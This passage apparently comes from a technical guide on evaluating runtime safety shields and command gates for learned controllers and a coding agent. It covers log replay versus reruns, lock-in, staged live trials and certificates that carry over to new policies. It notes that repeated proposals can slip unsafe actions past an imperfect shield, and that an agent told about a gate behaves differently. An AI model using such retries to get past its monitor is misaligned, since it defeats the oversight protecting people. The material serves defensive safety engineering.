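which reaches 0.10 at a *p* of about 0.16. A coding agent may be harmless once it stops, but an aircraft isn't.

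The log also has to record when harm occurred. Using those times, Zhao and colleagues could certify from the same 1,000 runs that the gated harm rate was at most 0.051. The limit rose to 0.111 when the times were missing, because they couldn't tell whether the gate would have stopped a run before or after the harm.

A gate that refuses a command and lets the agent try again is more like a shield that returns control. After a refusal, the agent reads a message that isn't in any logged run. A shield can also give the agent input that isn't in the logs. For example, Lee's drone shield writes its altered command back into the policy's input.

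Zhao and colleagues first used the log alone to calculate best-case and worst-case limits. In the best case, the agent does nothing after a refusal, and in the worst case, it breaks a rule whenever it has another step left after a refusal. The table gives these limits for two gates applied to the same 7,200 logged runs.

| Gate | Runs with a blocked command | Harm rate from the log alone | Harm rate with reruns | Live harm rate |
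|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 14% | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.279 | 0.288 |
| Stricter | 41% | 0.100 to 0.451 | 0.158 | 0.165 |

They would approve a gate only if harm was at most 0.25 and task success at least 0.37, allowing for sampling error. The log alone wasn't enough to decide either case.

To close the gap, they had saved a copy of the agent's working environment before every command with a high risk score. They restored the copy from just before each run's first block, refused the command and let the agent continue. With the stricter gate, 730 of these continuations were harmful. Another 387 harmful runs contained no blocked command, and in 23 runs the harm came before a block at the final step. In total, 1,140 of 7,200 runs were harmful, a rate of 0.158. The reruns, like the live trials, led to approving the stricter gate and rejecting the looser one.

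Counting every refusal as a stop would have put the looser gate's harm rate just below 0.25, well under its live rate. A designer makes the same mistake by replaying logs through a shield and assuming that each intervention ends the danger.

The reruns may still slightly underestimate harm. Zhao and colleagues made four such comparisons, and live harm was higher in all of them, by 0.001 to 0.008. For both gates in the table, the 90% interval for the difference excludes zero. Restoring a saved state is also difficult. In an earlier version of the procedure, none of ten checks on states restored from later in a run succeeded, and the final checks covered only files.

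Replay also assumes that knowing about the gate doesn't change the agent's behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the gate in its instructions, the share of runs that ended early was seven percentage points higher than with the same gate unannounced. Retraining the policy behind a new shield would also break this assumption.

### Simulations that start from logged states

For a robot, the equivalent of a saved environment is a simulator set to a recorded state. That state must include everything that affects what happens next, including the robot's speed, the positions of obstacles, the policy's internal memory, the shield's current mode and any timers. People are harder to restore, because a simulated nurse who repeats her recorded walk won't step aside for a robot that brakes earlier than the real one did. The simulator therefore needs a model of how she reacts.

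A designer who hasn't chosen a trip threshold needs to save only the states where the risk score reaches a new high for that run, because a gate with a fixed threshold can first block a command only at one of them. If the scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, the first block can come only at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7. Zhao and colleagues prove that these states are enough to test every threshold in a given range, apart from cases that the log already settles. In their experiment with two gates, this would have required 6,332 saved states instead of 16,456.

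The same rule should work for a shield's trip threshold. Testing different release thresholds requires no extra saved states, because everything after the first trip is simulated.

The simulations have to run long enough to capture long fallback spells. In the two-mode example with a 2% release chance, 36% of fallback spells last more than 50 steps. If each simulation ends after 50 steps and the designer discards the unfinished spells, the remaining spells average about 21 steps instead of 50. With an average of 20 steps between trips, the estimated fallback share is then 52% instead of 71%. The designer should instead record each unfinished spell as "at least 50 steps".

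The simulations should also continue after the policy regains control. Just after release, the robot may still be facing the trolley, so the policy may trip the shield more often than it does in the ordinary driving recorded in the logs. If the chance of a trip were 50% per step after each release, the fallback share would be 96%.

### Shadow mode and staged live trials

In shadow mode, a new shield runs on the working machine but isn't connected to the actuators. It receives live sensor readings and records what it would have done. This can reveal faults that old recordings miss, such as readings that arrive late when the computer is busy. But the shield's decisions still don't affect the next state, so shadow mode is no better than replay at detecting lock-in.

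*Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024) also uses "shadow mode" for training in which the learning agent takes control in some states. If a report says that engineers tested a component in shadow mode, the reader should check whether the component could control anything.

Eventually, the shield has to control the real machine. Live trials expose people to the risk under test, so it makes sense to start with the least dangerous conditions. The linen robot could begin in an empty corridor at low speed, with someone holding a stop button. The next stage could add a foam trolley, parked where the robot is likely to get stuck. Later stages could take place on a quiet ward at night and then during a normal day. The designer should decide beforehand what result would end the trial.

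It also helps to make a prediction before seeing the live results, as Zhao and colleagues did. A designer could find out how much replay misses by running the same shield live with several release thresholds. Replay gives the same first trips for every threshold, so any differences in the live results beyond chance must come from what happens after a trip.

Rare obstacles make short trials unreliable. Suppose passing nurses cause nine in ten trips, each followed by two fallback steps, and parked trolleys cause the rest, each followed by 500. The average fallback spell is then 51.8 steps, and with 20 policy steps between trips, the agent spends 72% of its steps in fallback. A trial with ten trips has a 35% chance of including no trolley, in which case the measured share would be about 9%.

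For the same reason, the designer should count independent runs rather than steps. If lock-in occurs in none of 299 independent runs, the designer can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 1% of runs under those conditions.

### What carries over to a new policy

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that some safety evidence remains valid when the designer replaces the policy. Their shield works out the set of permitted actions before each decision and uses the fallback if the policy's proposal is outside it. The probability of a safety violation during a run is then at most

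Γ + Σε<sub>*t*</sub> + η.

Γ covers the risk that the true state is at some point outside the region the shield considers possible. Each ε<sub>*t*</sub> covers an error in computing the permitted set at step *t*, and η covers the remaining risk in the design, including the fallback. The bound holds for any policy, even one that looks for mistakes in the shield, if the policy can reach the actuators only through the shield and the three error limits hold for every policy.

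A shield that tests proposals one by one may not meet this last condition. Suppose it wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time and its errors are independent. If the policy keeps trying after each rejection, the chance that the shield accepts at least one of ten unsafe proposals is 40%, and with 50 proposals it is 92%. A shim that tries several alternatives to end a lock-in creates the same risk, so the designer can't simply reuse an error rate from tests with single proposals.

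Wan and colleagues also warn that a threshold calibrated on runs of one policy may not hold for another. This applies to conformal methods such as Shojaei's recovery deadline. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* depends on the policy and the barrier function together, so it presumably has to start gathering statistical evidence again when the policy changes.

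The theorem does not limit how often the fallback takes over. In the two-mode example, a new policy that trips the shield on 1% of steps would have a fallback share of 33%, and one that trips it on 10% would have a share of 83%. Pandya and colleagues found a smaller difference with a guardrail that advises simulated drivers. It intervened 62.1% of the time with an ordinary driver and 72.4% of the time with one who followed only advice that seemed urgent. The ordinary driver reached the goal in 64.2% of runs and the other driver in 41.6%. A designer who changes the policy may therefore keep the safety proof but still has to repeat the live trial to check for lock-in.

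Some needless fallback comes from the sensors. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another, and the sensors can barely distinguish them. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1,

where α is the chance of an error in the permitted set in the unsafe situation, β is the chance of rejecting the action in the safe one, and δ measures how well the sensors tell the two apart, from 0 to 1. If δ is 0.2 and the designer allows an error rate of 5%, the shield must reject the safe action at least 75% of the time. A different policy can avoid this only by proposing something that is safe in both situations.

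### What to record in a live trial

The table describes five invented runs of the linen robot, each 1,000 steps long. A rejected proposal is one the shield would block if the policy were in control at that step.

| What happens | Fallback share | Longest fallback spell | Switches | Rejected proposals | Linen delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops often in a crowded lobby | 40% | 12 steps | 130 | 35% | Yes |
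| Brakes and releases behind a slow nurse | 45% | 1 step | 900 | 45% | Yes |
| Shuttles back and forth in front of a trolley | 45% | 1 step | 900 | 45% | No |
| Stands in front of a trolley | 90% | 900 steps | 1 | 90% | No |
| Stays latched after the nurse has left | 90% | 900 steps | 1 | 1% | No |

The robot behind the slow nurse and the one shuttling in front of the trolley differ only in task completion. The last two runs differ only in the share of rejected proposals. A high share means the policy needs to propose a different action, while a low share during a long fallback spell means the release rule is the problem. To measure this share, the system has to keep querying the policy while the fallback is in control, as Phan and colleagues do for retraining.

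*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines a similar intervention rate and averages it over the states the shielded agent visits. A replay averages over the states the logged policy visited, so its figure can be very different. The paper's shield overrides only unsafe proposals and has no latch, so its intervention rate equals its fallback share.

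The trial should also record where each trip happened, because a hundred trips beside one trolley in a ward need a different remedy from a hundred trips in different places. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) reports between 241 and 1,354 shield interventions, depending on the set-up, in tests with 200 runs each. The interventions added up because the agent kept meeting the same obstacles.

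Something other than the shield should count safety violations, because a shield that doesn't detect a hazard will neither prevent the violation nor record it. *LabGuard* (2026) attached safety monitors to robot controllers in a simulated laboratory and reports intervention rates of at most 0.5%. In the main tests, the safety layer also logged the violations, and an independent check covered only one experiment on pouring. For the linen robot, a ceiling camera or staff reports would provide a separate count.

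The trial has to continue after the fallback takes over. In the driving tests of Pandya and colleagues, a guardrail that could only stop had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, but the guarded agent reached the goal no more often than the unguarded one. It is better to let each run continue until the task is complete or a fixed deadline passes. A robot still standing safely in the corridor at the deadline should then be counted as not having delivered the linen.
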